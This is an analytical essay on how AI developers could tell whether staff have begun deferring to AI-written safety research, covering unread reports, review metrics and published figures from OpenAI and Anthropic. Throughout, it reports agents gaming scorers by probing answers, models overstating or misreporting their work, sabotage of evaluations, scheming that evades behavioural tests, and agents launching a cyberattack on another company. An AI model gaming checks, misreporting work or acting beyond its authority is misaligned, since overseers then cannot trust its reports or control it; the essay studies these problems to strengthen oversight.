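The news reports don't say whether people or models graded the test conversations, or how the researchers first noticed the problem. Models did much of the simulating and grading for GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, so OpenAI probably didn't test the next version mostly by hand. The researchers may well have read the worst transcripts before raising their concerns. If they did, a trace would mark the finding as checked.

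Even if they did, people have the most reason to check bad results, because plenty of staff would like to find a mistake in a test that threatens a launch. If a faulty grader had instead rated GPT-6.1 Astra as honest, the launch would have gone ahead unless someone had questioned the good result. The shelved release shows that people at OpenAI act on alarming results, but not whether they would notice a falsely reassuring one. A more informative figure would be how often staff reject a passing result, as Apollo in effect did with its own low rates.

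The decision also concerned only public release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Developers use their models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could unknowingly use a model with hidden aims to automate its research, or even to replace its safety researchers. It proposes that each company set up a board to supervise decisions about internal use.

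As an added safeguard, GPT-6 Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The decision to allow internal use should also be traced to see whether it rests on a model's verdict, because a model that staff use internally may help write the tests for its own release.

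## How much AI-produced safety research does no one read in full?

Tracing covers only the research behind a particular decision. The *unread share* is the fraction of everything a developer's AI systems have written about safety that no person has read in full. It matters because people can't object to findings they haven't seen.

When an AI agent writes a report that no one reads in full, there may be no person who knows about the run that crashed or the result that looked too good. Managers have always left many reports unread, but the people who wrote them knew about such problems.

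### What counts as research, and what counts as reading

The unread share depends heavily on what counts as a piece of research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote 1,601 "mini-papers", each proposing a way to make a model safer. The human authors reported the ten winning methods in a single paper. If people had read only the ten winning mini-papers, 99.4% of the mini-papers would be unread, but the unread share would be zero if only the final paper counted as research.

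A reasonable unit to count is any document with a conclusion that someone could rely on, such as an experiment report or a review of a test. The developer has to keep using the same unit, because an agent that merges five reports into one changes the count without changing what anyone reads.

"Reading" is just as elastic:

| What a person did | Mistakes this could expose |
|---|---|
| Opened the document | None |
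| Read the summary | Claims that are implausible on their face |
| Read the whole write-up | Weak arguments, badly chosen tests, limitations buried near the end |
| Compared it with the code, data or transcripts | Skipped steps and misreported results |
| Reproduced the result | Lucky runs and errors in the original experiment |

The unread share uses the third row as its cutoff. Software can catch the worst cases by logging how long somebody had a document open. A 3,000-word report takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a person who closed it after 40 seconds didn't read it. A person who had it open for an hour may have been doing something else, so readers should also expect an occasional question about the details.

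The checks in the lower rows of the table quickly become time-consuming. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors read the agents' papers and rejected both. The team running the experiment then spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong. They found, for instance, that the agents had dropped promising ideas because of results from poor or synthetic data. At fifty hours per project, checking the logs of 1,000 such projects would take one person about 25 years. The original authors could tell from the papers alone that the work was bad, which is some support for setting the cutoff at the whole write-up.

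### Working out the unread share

Suppose a developer's agents produce 1,000 safety write-ups in a month. Staff read 120 in full and only the summaries of another 300. That leaves 88% that no one has read in full and 58% that no one has read at all. Both figures are worth reporting, because a company could bring the second down to zero by having staff skim every summary while the first stayed at 88%.

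These percentages give a failed idea for speeding up a test the same weight as the report that clears a model for release. A developer can correct for this by computing the share again for only the write-ups that fed a safety decision. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 did, at each of two developers:

| | Read in full, out of 1,000 | Unread share | Read in full, out of the 40 | Unread share of the 40 |
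|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 120 | 88% | 36 | 10% |
| Developer B | 600 | 40% | 10 | 75% |

Developer B looks much less careful on the research that mattered, despite its much better overall figure. This could easily happen if its staff read the short reports that arrive in quiet weeks but don't finish the long ones that arrive just before a release.

A write-up can also affect a decision indirectly. The agents in the project by Chen and colleagues read one another's results on a shared forum and extended one another's code. In one run without the forum, the best method against *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when agents had the forum. This suggests that the agents use what other agents write, though it is only one run. A mistake in a post that no person has read could therefore reach a report that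 people rely on. The 40 should include any write-up that an agent used to produce another of the 40.

How staff choose what to read also matters. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 write-ups contain a serious mistake that a careful reader would spot. If staff pick their 120 at random, they will find about six of these mistakes, with only about a 0.2% chance of finding none. They would know that something was wrong even though 88% of the write-ups went unread, but not which of the 880 unread write-ups contain the other 44 mistakes, so by the working test the developer is still deferring on all 880. If staff read whatever looks most interesting, they learn much less about the rest.

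### What people read in two automated alignment projects

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude an open problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of that gap it recovers, so a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores three-quarters.

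Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

People had done much of the work beforehand. They chose a problem where a single number measures success, built the tests and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Agents without assigned directions converged on a few ideas and made slower progress.

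The results also transferred unevenly. On new datasets, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding, which was still double the human baseline, according to a passage quoted in *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026). Another method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models they were developed on.

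The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained from many random starting points and kept whichever result happened to score best. The researchers evidently examined the runs closely enough to discover this. They also explain five of the agents' methods in detail, and report that understanding and verifying the solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. But they used Claude to sort the ideas by type. They don't report how many of the agents' findings a person read, and the 800 hours measure the agents' working time.

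In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents the broader task of reducing ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using small open models. Each agent repeatedly wrote a mini-paper describing a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for *reward hacking* (gaming a measure instead of doing the task). On tests that the agents had never seen, models trained with the top-ranked methods did better than the original models on all ten failures.

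Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

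A second expert reviewed every human idea, while two Claude monitors reviewed the agents' methods. One checked the code against the rules, and the other compared it with the mini-paper. After the runs, Claude searched the records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 cases. The mini-papers are meant to help a person understand each method, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many anyone read. They print one winning method next to a human idea and compare the two, so somebody has presumably read that one.

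Reading all of them would have cost more than producing them. At twenty minutes each, reading them would have taken about 534 hours, or about $80,000 at the $150 an hour that the project paid its human researchers. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, or at most $9,600 for the ten runs, not counting the computers that trained the models.

It was probably sensible not to spend that money. Most of the 1,601 methods lost, and the winners were the ones that scored best. People checked the tests instead, inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each test. That is a fairly light check, because if 5% of a test's answer key were wrong, a sample of 25 questions would contain no errors about 28% of the time. But each failure had several tests, which helps a great deal. When Chen and colleagues let three teams optimise for a single jailbreak test each, the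 winning methods did well on that test but, on average, no better than the original model on three others. Someone reading the winning mini-papers might well have missed this.

The same project included an early experiment that was closer to a real safety decision. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of aligning an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best method closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's own training of the released model. If a developer used such a method on a model it meant to release, the write-up of that method would be one of the 40 that somebody has to read.

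### What a summary leaves out

Staff who can't read everything will read summaries. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much those summaries would have to leave out. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, they would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time can read roughly 100 million words a day. An AI would therefore have to condense every 10,000 pages into one for people to read. Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million to one by 2030 if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate.

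This calculation counts everything the agents generate, including their reasoning and dead ends, and people don't review all of a human colleague's thinking either. The number of agents is also hypothetical. Lermen cites Wen and colleagues as already running thousands of agents in parallel, but their experiments used teams of nine, and they mentioned thousands only as a possibility. Even with a tenth as many agents and only a tenth of their output worth reading, there would still be 100 times too much to read.

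An accurate summary can leave out something a reader needs to know before deciding whether to use a method. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write that the agents' methods reduce failures "while preserving general capability". The abstract doesn't mention that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Those results are in an appendix. The methods still passed the capability check because the samples were too small to establish that a drop of that size was real. As the appendix explains, the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

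Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, describes AI systems whose write-ups look better than the work behind them. In Greenblatt's experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the trickier parts of a large task and then listed at length what they had done. If they mentioned a gap at all, they might describe it as a limitation or as future work. Runs that cheated or overstated their results achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's opinion of the quality could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress.

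This makes summaries a poor guide to what deserves a full reading, because write-ups that oversell will tend to look the most promising. Greenblatt did find one easy remedy, which is to ask the AI directly whether it completed all its instructions. It typically admitted at once that it hadn't. A developer could require every write-up to begin with an answer to that question.

Greenblatt's account rests mostly on personal experience with older models, given unusually hard tasks and long unsupervised runs. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that these behaviours would be much rarer within a year, except on work that is very hard to check. The evidence since then is mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting in November 2026 that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking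 how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test of how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, compared with 39% for the next best model and 78% for Grok.

Reading the raw logs doesn't necessarily give researchers a better understanding. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. A write-up can likewise count as read even if the reader misunderstood it, and only something like an audit of readers' comprehension would reveal that.

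### Research that has no score

Both Anthropic projects used a numerical measure to determine whether a method worked. Carlsmith separates research that experiments or formal proofs can check from conceptual research, which people have to judge by thinking about it. An experiment can show whether a training method reduces lying on a certain test. One conceptual question is whether a model's good behaviour in tests is evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful enough to resist correction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such open-ended research.

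A developer should report the unread share separately for empirical and conceptual research, because it means something different for each. An unread share of 95% may be acceptable for experiments with sound tests and a hidden set of questions, because a bad method will usually get a bad score. Conceptual arguments have no comparable test, so an argument that nobody reads goes unchecked. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research can help with conceptual research by testing and improving the methods that people use to evaluate AI work.

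If people can read only some of the conceptual work, they might have an AI choose which pieces they read. In August 2026, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, measured whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer, which is a closely related skill.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

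The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, and the other 18 models were all in that range. If all 19 models were guessing, the best would reach 60% more than a third of the time. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was free to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time, so luck may not be the whole explanation. But it was still well below the researchers' 77%, and progress on mathematics and coding evidently hadn't carried over to this kind of judgement.

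Part of the problem is that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it, even when instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. A developer that used one of these models to choose what its staff read would probably do little better than choosing at random, and a random sample would at least give an unbiased estimate of how common mistakes are.

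Before any discussion, human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% with discussion and strong confidence, and reached 77% only with the two-point gap in scores. One commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that each proposal got only about ten minutes of a person's attention, so people might agree more if they had more time. Even so, one person's quick reading of a conceptual argument is a weak check, so developers should record how many people read each piece of this kind of work and whether they discussed it.

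People who read write-ups one at a time can also miss mistakes that several share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research agents have the same weights and training data, and their studies often rest on the same assumptions. Suppose five reports conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If they all depend on one mistaken assumption, all five could be wrong in one case in five. Someone has to read the reports together to look for shared assumptions, and the unread share doesn't measure whether anyone has.

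No AI developer appears to publish the share of its AI-produced safety research that no one reads in full. A company can easily count its agents' write-ups, since they are already on file, but to calculate the share it also has to record who read each one and how thoroughly. For the 1,601 mini-papers, the three authors could start by listing the ones they have read.

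## What combination of readings would show that deference has begun?

Each of the five signs can have an innocent explanation. Review time falls when the code gets better, overrides fall when the AI makes fewer mistakes, and people may not need to read an experiment that a hidden test has already scored. A developer is deferring only if its decisions depend on the AI's answers and nobody would notice a wrong answer in time. A figure that measures only one of these two conditions can't show that deference has begun.

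### Which readings to pair

The most informative pairs combine a measure of how much depends on the AI with a measure of how well people catch its mistakes. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest pairing AI use in high-stakes decisions with defects in AI outputs. Suppose staff adopted an AI's recommendation unchanged in 3 of 12 major decisions last year and in 8 of 12 this year. Better advice could explain the increase, but that is hard to believe if the share of serious defects found only after release also rose from 10% to 40%, because staff would then be relying on the AI more while catching fewer of its mistakes in time.

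Even this pair of readings can mislead, because a company that had begun to look harder for old defects would also find more of them late. The pair is also slow to reveal deference, since late defects take months to appear.

Another useful pair of readings is the number of sabotage incidents and the rate at which oversight catches sabotage. Chan and colleagues propose counting the incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert real research, for example by manipulating an evaluation. They warn that the count could be far too low, since a system may try to avoid detection. In a separate experiment, the company would instruct an AI to attempt sabotage in a copy of its systems and measure how many attempts its oversight catches. If recorded incidents fell from six to four while the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the estimated number of attempts would rise from about ten to about twenty.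 A company that published only the incident count would seem to have improved.

### Two developers with the same override rate

At two invented developers, Alder and Birch, staff spend twenty minutes on each AI-written safety report they review and overrule 2% of the reports. An outsider who saw only those two figures would think the companies were equally careful.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
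| Review time per report | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Seeded errors caught | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Comprehension audits passed | 20 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| Decision-relevant research that no one read in full | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that a person notices a wrong report | 72% | 8% |
| Wrong reports that get through, out of 40 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

The last two rows follow from the others. To catch a wrong report, a person has to read it and spot the mistake. The chance of both is 72% at Alder (90% × 80%) and 8% at Birch (40% × 20%).

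If every override was justified, the override formula gives an error rate of about 2.5% for Alder's reports and about 10% for Birch's. Suppose each release decision draws on 40 reports, and unread reports are wrong as often as the ones that are read. Alder would then average one wrong report per release and usually catch it, while Birch would average four and let nearly all of them through.

By the working test, Birch is deferring to its AI on almost everything that decides a release. Alder does much better, but the test applies to each question separately, so Alder is still deferring on the four of its 40 reports that nobody read. Its managers need to know which four those are, because if one is the report on whether the model deceives users, Alder has deferred on the question that mattered most.

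The calculation leaves out the audits because people who don't understand a system also tend to miss errors seeded in it, so including both would count the same weakness twice. But seeded errors only test whether people catch mistakes that somebody thought of, so the audits are still useful for judging how a team would handle other mistakes. Ten of Birch's 22 audited teams could not explain their own work, so they are unlikely to cope with a mistake that nobody anticipated.

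The samples are small, so Alder's true catch rate could be as low as 44%, and Birch's as high as 56%. Still, if the two companies' reviewers were equally good, a gap this wide would appear only about 2% of the time. The same is true of the gap in audit results. Both gaps are much less likely to appear by chance than either one alone, which is a good reason to run two separate tests.

When one reading is good and the other is bad, they can show where the problem lies. A company with Alder's reviewers and Birch's unread share would notice 32% of wrong reports. Its reviewers are good, but there are too few of them for the volume of work. A company with Birch's reviewers and Alder's unread share would notice only 18%. Its reviewers read nearly everything but miss most of the errors, so hiring more would achieve little.

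### When should a developer stop?

Even if Birch published all these figures, nothing would oblige it to act on them. Bodkin and colleagues raise this objection to metrics for automated research in general, asking what value would indicate too much risk. Existing proposals for pausing AI development mostly tie the pause to properties of the model, such as a dangerous capability or evidence of misalignment, and some newer ones add limits on computing power. Bodkin and colleagues would instead tie it to what staff understand, with a failed comprehension audit as the trigger.

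This has a clear advantage over a rule such as "stop if the unread share exceeds 50%", because the auditors have examined a particular piece of work, so the company knows what to stop and what would allow it to start again. But a failed audit isn't enough to decide when a whole company should stop. Alder failed two audits, so it would also have to hold back some work, and even a careful company is likely to fail one audit in 22.

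Bodkin and colleagues let each developer set, in its safety framework, how many failures bring harsher consequences. One possible threshold is five failures in 22. A company with Birch's failure rate would reach it about 99% of the time, and a company with a true failure rate of 10% would reach it about 6% of the time.

Many researchers doubt that lines like this track the real danger. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier companies. The interviewees were divided over *red lines*, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Interviewees also raised objections. One argued that the more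 concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk people are worried about. Another thought verifying companies' compliance would be a nightmare. A third said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless.

The decoupling argument is a strong objection to a limit on the unread share. A company could exceed a 50% limit because its agents run thousands of well-tested experiments, or stay under it while nobody reads the one report that matters. The argument is weaker against failed audits, which measure something close to the actual worry that nobody understands a system the company relies on. Still, a team that understands its work perfectly could pass an audit and may then accept the next AI report unread. Audits are also less transparent, because an auditor's opinion is harder for outsiders to verify than a number.

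The interviews are limited evidence here because Field and colleagues asked about red lines for autonomous AI research, not for human understanding, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. Almost all of those 25 favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. But someone would still have to decide what to do after reading the reports.

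### Warnings that add up

Intelligence agencies have long had to act on signs that are ambiguous on their own. During the Cold War, the United States used a method called *indications and warning* to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applies this method to AI. An *indicator* is something that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. One indication, or several together, can trigger a planned response.

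The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, the evidence comes only from research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 4 includes cases where three or more indicators appear together, and at level 5 the means of control have failed. Using several levels partly addresses the interviewees' complaint, because no single threshold has to match the risk exactly.

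However, the indicators themselves would miss unacknowledged deference. All seven are behaviours of AI systems, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention Yoshua Bengio's distinction between "active" loss of control, in which the system undermines human control, and "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Birch's problem is the passive kind, so if its AI behaved well, Birch could stay at level 0 while its staff checked almost nothing.

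The Institute for Security and Technology later used the method on real incidents in which frontier models acted against outside systems without anyone specifically authorising it. Its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a "concerning convergence of behaviors" and raises questions about monitoring and disclosure. The method can show that several signs support the same conclusion, but it prompts action only if people have already agreed on a response.

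To detect deference, a developer would need indicators about its people as well as its models. It might commit itself in advance to something like this:

| What the readings show | Response |
|---|---|
| One proxy worsens, such as review minutes or comments | Find out why, without restricting anything |
| AI use in major decisions and late-found defects rise together | Seed errors in the work behind the next safety decision, and have a second person review it blind |
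| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors, or nobody has read a finding that the decision depends on | Postpone the decision until people have checked the evidence |
| Many audits fail, or the same unit fails repeatedly | Suspend the unit's releases until outside auditors confirm that it has fixed the problem |

Alder would reach the third row only if one of its unread reports turned out to be decisive, and a few hours of reading might move it back out. Birch would be in the last row. The cut-offs are arbitrary, which does little harm if crossing one means that somebody has to read 24 reports, about a day's work at twenty minutes each. It would do far more harm if crossing one led a government to shut a project down. The more disruptive a response is, the stronger the evidence needed to trigger it should be.

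### When less checking is warranted

A developer may have good reasons to check less. Chan and colleagues compare AI research tools to high-level programming languages, which let people write far more complex software than they could in machine code. The software still does roughly what its programmers intended, although Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that compiler bugs can cause subtle problems.

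People trust compilers for reasons beyond their good record. A language standard specifies what a program should do, engineers can compile the same program with two compilers and compare the results, and many users report bugs in popular compilers. Safety assessments have no comparable standard for a right answer. The analogy therefore supports delegating work that someone can compare with an independent result, such as making training code faster without changing its output, but it gives little support to letting an AI decide whether its successor is safe.

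In the Redwood Research post on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt argues for going much further. Greenblatt cites competitive pressure and also expects that people will eventually be unable to contain a sufficiently capable AI that works against them. If developers build AIs that capable anyway, they will have to trust them. Greenblatt would much prefer more time for safety work and says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks.

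On this view, deference is safe only if the AI isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims while appearing aligned. The AI must also make a real effort on confusing, open-ended problems, such as deciding how to handle the risks of AI, because an AI with no hidden aims could still do careless work where nobody can check it. Greenblatt tentatively sets the target at research ability and judgment that match the best human experts, sustained over the equivalent of decades of human work.

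Greenblatt doesn't require perfection, because a good enough AI could help make its successors better aligned. He is fairly confident that something like this self-correction is possible, but not about how hard it is to achieve. The post also recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. If the start is good, Greenblatt guesses that the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over outside threats.

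Bodkin and colleagues disagree with Greenblatt about what to do if the evidence isn't ready. They endorse a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They would keep that rule until someone produces a strong *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Greenblatt would compare deference with the available alternatives, and accepts that it might become the best option while still being extremely risky. Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers can stop and wait, and if they can, Bodkin and colleagues have the better rule.

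Neither position excuses Birch. Greenblatt's argument is about developers that have tested whether their AI is trustworthy, but Birch has stopped noticing its AI's mistakes.

### Evidence that the AI didn't supply

For narrow tasks, a developer can test whether deference is warranted by giving people and the AI the same seeded errors, as Anthropic did when it compared its command classifier with human testers. It can also have people carefully recheck a random sample of the work the AI approved. If the AI catches more errors than people do and the recheck finds few serious ones, the developer has good grounds for relying on the AI for that task.

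Work that people can't easily check needs other tests. Greenblatt suggests several:

- Developers could have an AI work on an unfamiliar problem in a field that people understand better than alignment. They would have to keep the known answers out of its training data.
- They could see whether it reproduces unpublished findings from research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
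- They could deliberately train an AI with weak oversight and then examine its work with better oversight. If the work turned out much worse than it had seemed, the AI had probably learned to satisfy its overseers, and an AI trained with normal oversight might do the same on harder problems.
- They could run a long trial. If the AI would later work alone for several months, a trial a fifth as long is affordable.

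All of these tests measure behaviour, so a scheming AI could pass them by behaving well until they were over. An AI that recognised the tests might behave differently in them, and a developer that kept adjusting its AI until it passed would have shown very little. Greenblatt's proposal assumes that somebody has dealt with scheming separately, so it can't also serve as evidence that they have.

The AI's own assurances are even weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is scheming. An honest AI and a scheming one would both say they are safe if asked, so the answer leaves the chance at 10%. Now suppose outsiders run a test that exposes half of all scheming AIs and wrongly accuses 5% of honest ones. If the AI passes, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 5.5%, because a scheming AI would have been more likely to fail.

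Honest mistakes create the same problem. An AI whose idea of deception is too narrow may write and grade a test based on that idea, then sincerely report that the model passed. Another copy of the same AI would probably agree, and even a different model may share the blind spot. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from people who examined the raw transcripts, or from results the AI could not influence.

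Greenblatt also wants the AIs to keep assessing how well deference is going and to bring people back in if that would be better. This is a useful extra check, but it can't be the only one, because an AI with poor judgment would use that same judgment to decide whether to bring people back in.

### Gaming the indicators

Once a release depends on these readings, staff have a reason to improve the numbers without improving the work. Birch could make most of its figures look respectable this way. Its reviewers could double their recorded review time by leaving reports open on the screen. If managers wanted a 5% override rate, reviewers who overrule 20 reports in 1,000 could reject another 30 over trivial wording. Teams could memorise AI-drafted answers to the questions auditors usually ask.

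The unread share is the easiest to manipulate. Nobody has read 24 of the 40 reports behind Birch's release. If the company reclassified 20 of the unread reports as "logs", only 4 of the remaining 20 would be unread, and the share would fall from 60% to 20%. To prevent this, the definition of a report should depend on how people used the document, not what the company called it. Chan and colleagues point out a similar problem with "human review", which could mean a quick glance in one company and a detailed audit in another.

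An indicator resists gaming if the easiest way to improve it is to do the work properly. Seeded errors come close to this if an outsider chooses them and reviewers don't know where they are, because a reviewer then has to find more errors to get a better score. Blind second reviews are similar, because the first reviewer can't know which reports a colleague will reread or what they will find. Audits are fairly hard to game if the auditors choose which work to examine and ask unplanned questions, since a team can rehearse only the questions it expects.

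Defects found late are hard to fake, but a company that stops investigating old problems will report fewer of them. It should therefore also report how much effort it put into looking.

Several indicators used together are harder to game, because a false improvement tends to appear in only one of them. If Birch's review time doubled and its reviewers still caught only two in ten seeded errors, either they didn't actually spend the extra time reviewing or it didn't help them catch more errors.

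Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking whether easily collected measures predict audit results. These include review comments and measures taken from staff's conversations with AI agents, such as how precise people's instructions are, how often they question the agent and how long they spend inspecting its output. A company could keep the measures that predict failures and drop the rest, but it would have to repeat the check regularly. If review comments stop predicting audit results after managers begin to reward them, reviewers have probably started commenting to raise the count.

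## What do the published figures show about OpenAI and Anthropic?

Alder and Birch are invented, and no outsider could fill in their table for a real company. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their internal use of AI in September 2026, and METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic in November. Most of these figures measure how much work AI agents do or how fast the models improve. The few about oversight mainly describe AI systems checking other AI systems.

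### How much research the agents do

OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours than the staff worked, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000.

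The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, and they can do a lot of work or very little in that time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, across parallel agents and the helpers they launch. This gives a rough idea of how much there is to check. A researcher who spends an hour a day checking her agents has about two and a half minutes for each hour they ran. Before June, she would have had at least seven and a half minutes for each hour.

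OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a list from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category has grown since, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remains a "minimal fraction" of the output. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

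The small share of planning is weaker support for that statement than it appears, because OpenAI measured the shares in tokens. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code in a day and a 500-token recommendation about which experiment to run next. Planning is then about 1% of its output, even if the researcher follows every recommendation without thinking about it. It would be more useful to know how many recommendations people adopt unchanged. Details of the monitoring would also be more useful, since an agent that watches a training run has to decide what counts as a problem.

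People at OpenAI have used their power to stop or restrict AI work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after its agents launched a cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. The pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release lasted two weeks. On August 7, OpenAI added further restrictions after early signs of dangerous hacking skill in its Astra model. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the total amount of research that needed checking probably fell very little.

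Anthropic published its own figures on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes to measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It rates the amount of research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels and reports the August results, which are the basis for the shares in this table.

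| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0–AL2 | Less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Roughly two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole process, from finding the problem to deploying the solution, with no person involved | None in any area measured |

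Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. It compiled the index behind these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and project documents. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company believes any frontier developer could do the same with its own data and have an outsider validate the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks.

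### When supervision is only nominal

AL4 and AL5 differ in whether a person supervises the AI, so the rating depends on what counts as supervision. In the busy month when nobody opened the transcripts behind the deception report, the AI did the entire analysis from a high-level prompt, but the researcher was still listed as the reviewer. Someone rating the task from Slack messages and project documents would probably conclude that the AI led it under human supervision, even though nobody was supervising it by the working test.

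Anthropic's finding that no area of its research is fully autonomous therefore can't rule out unacknowledged deference, because the company would most likely have recorded such work at AL4. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that there is far more work in which deference could occur without anyone noticing, but not that it has occurred.

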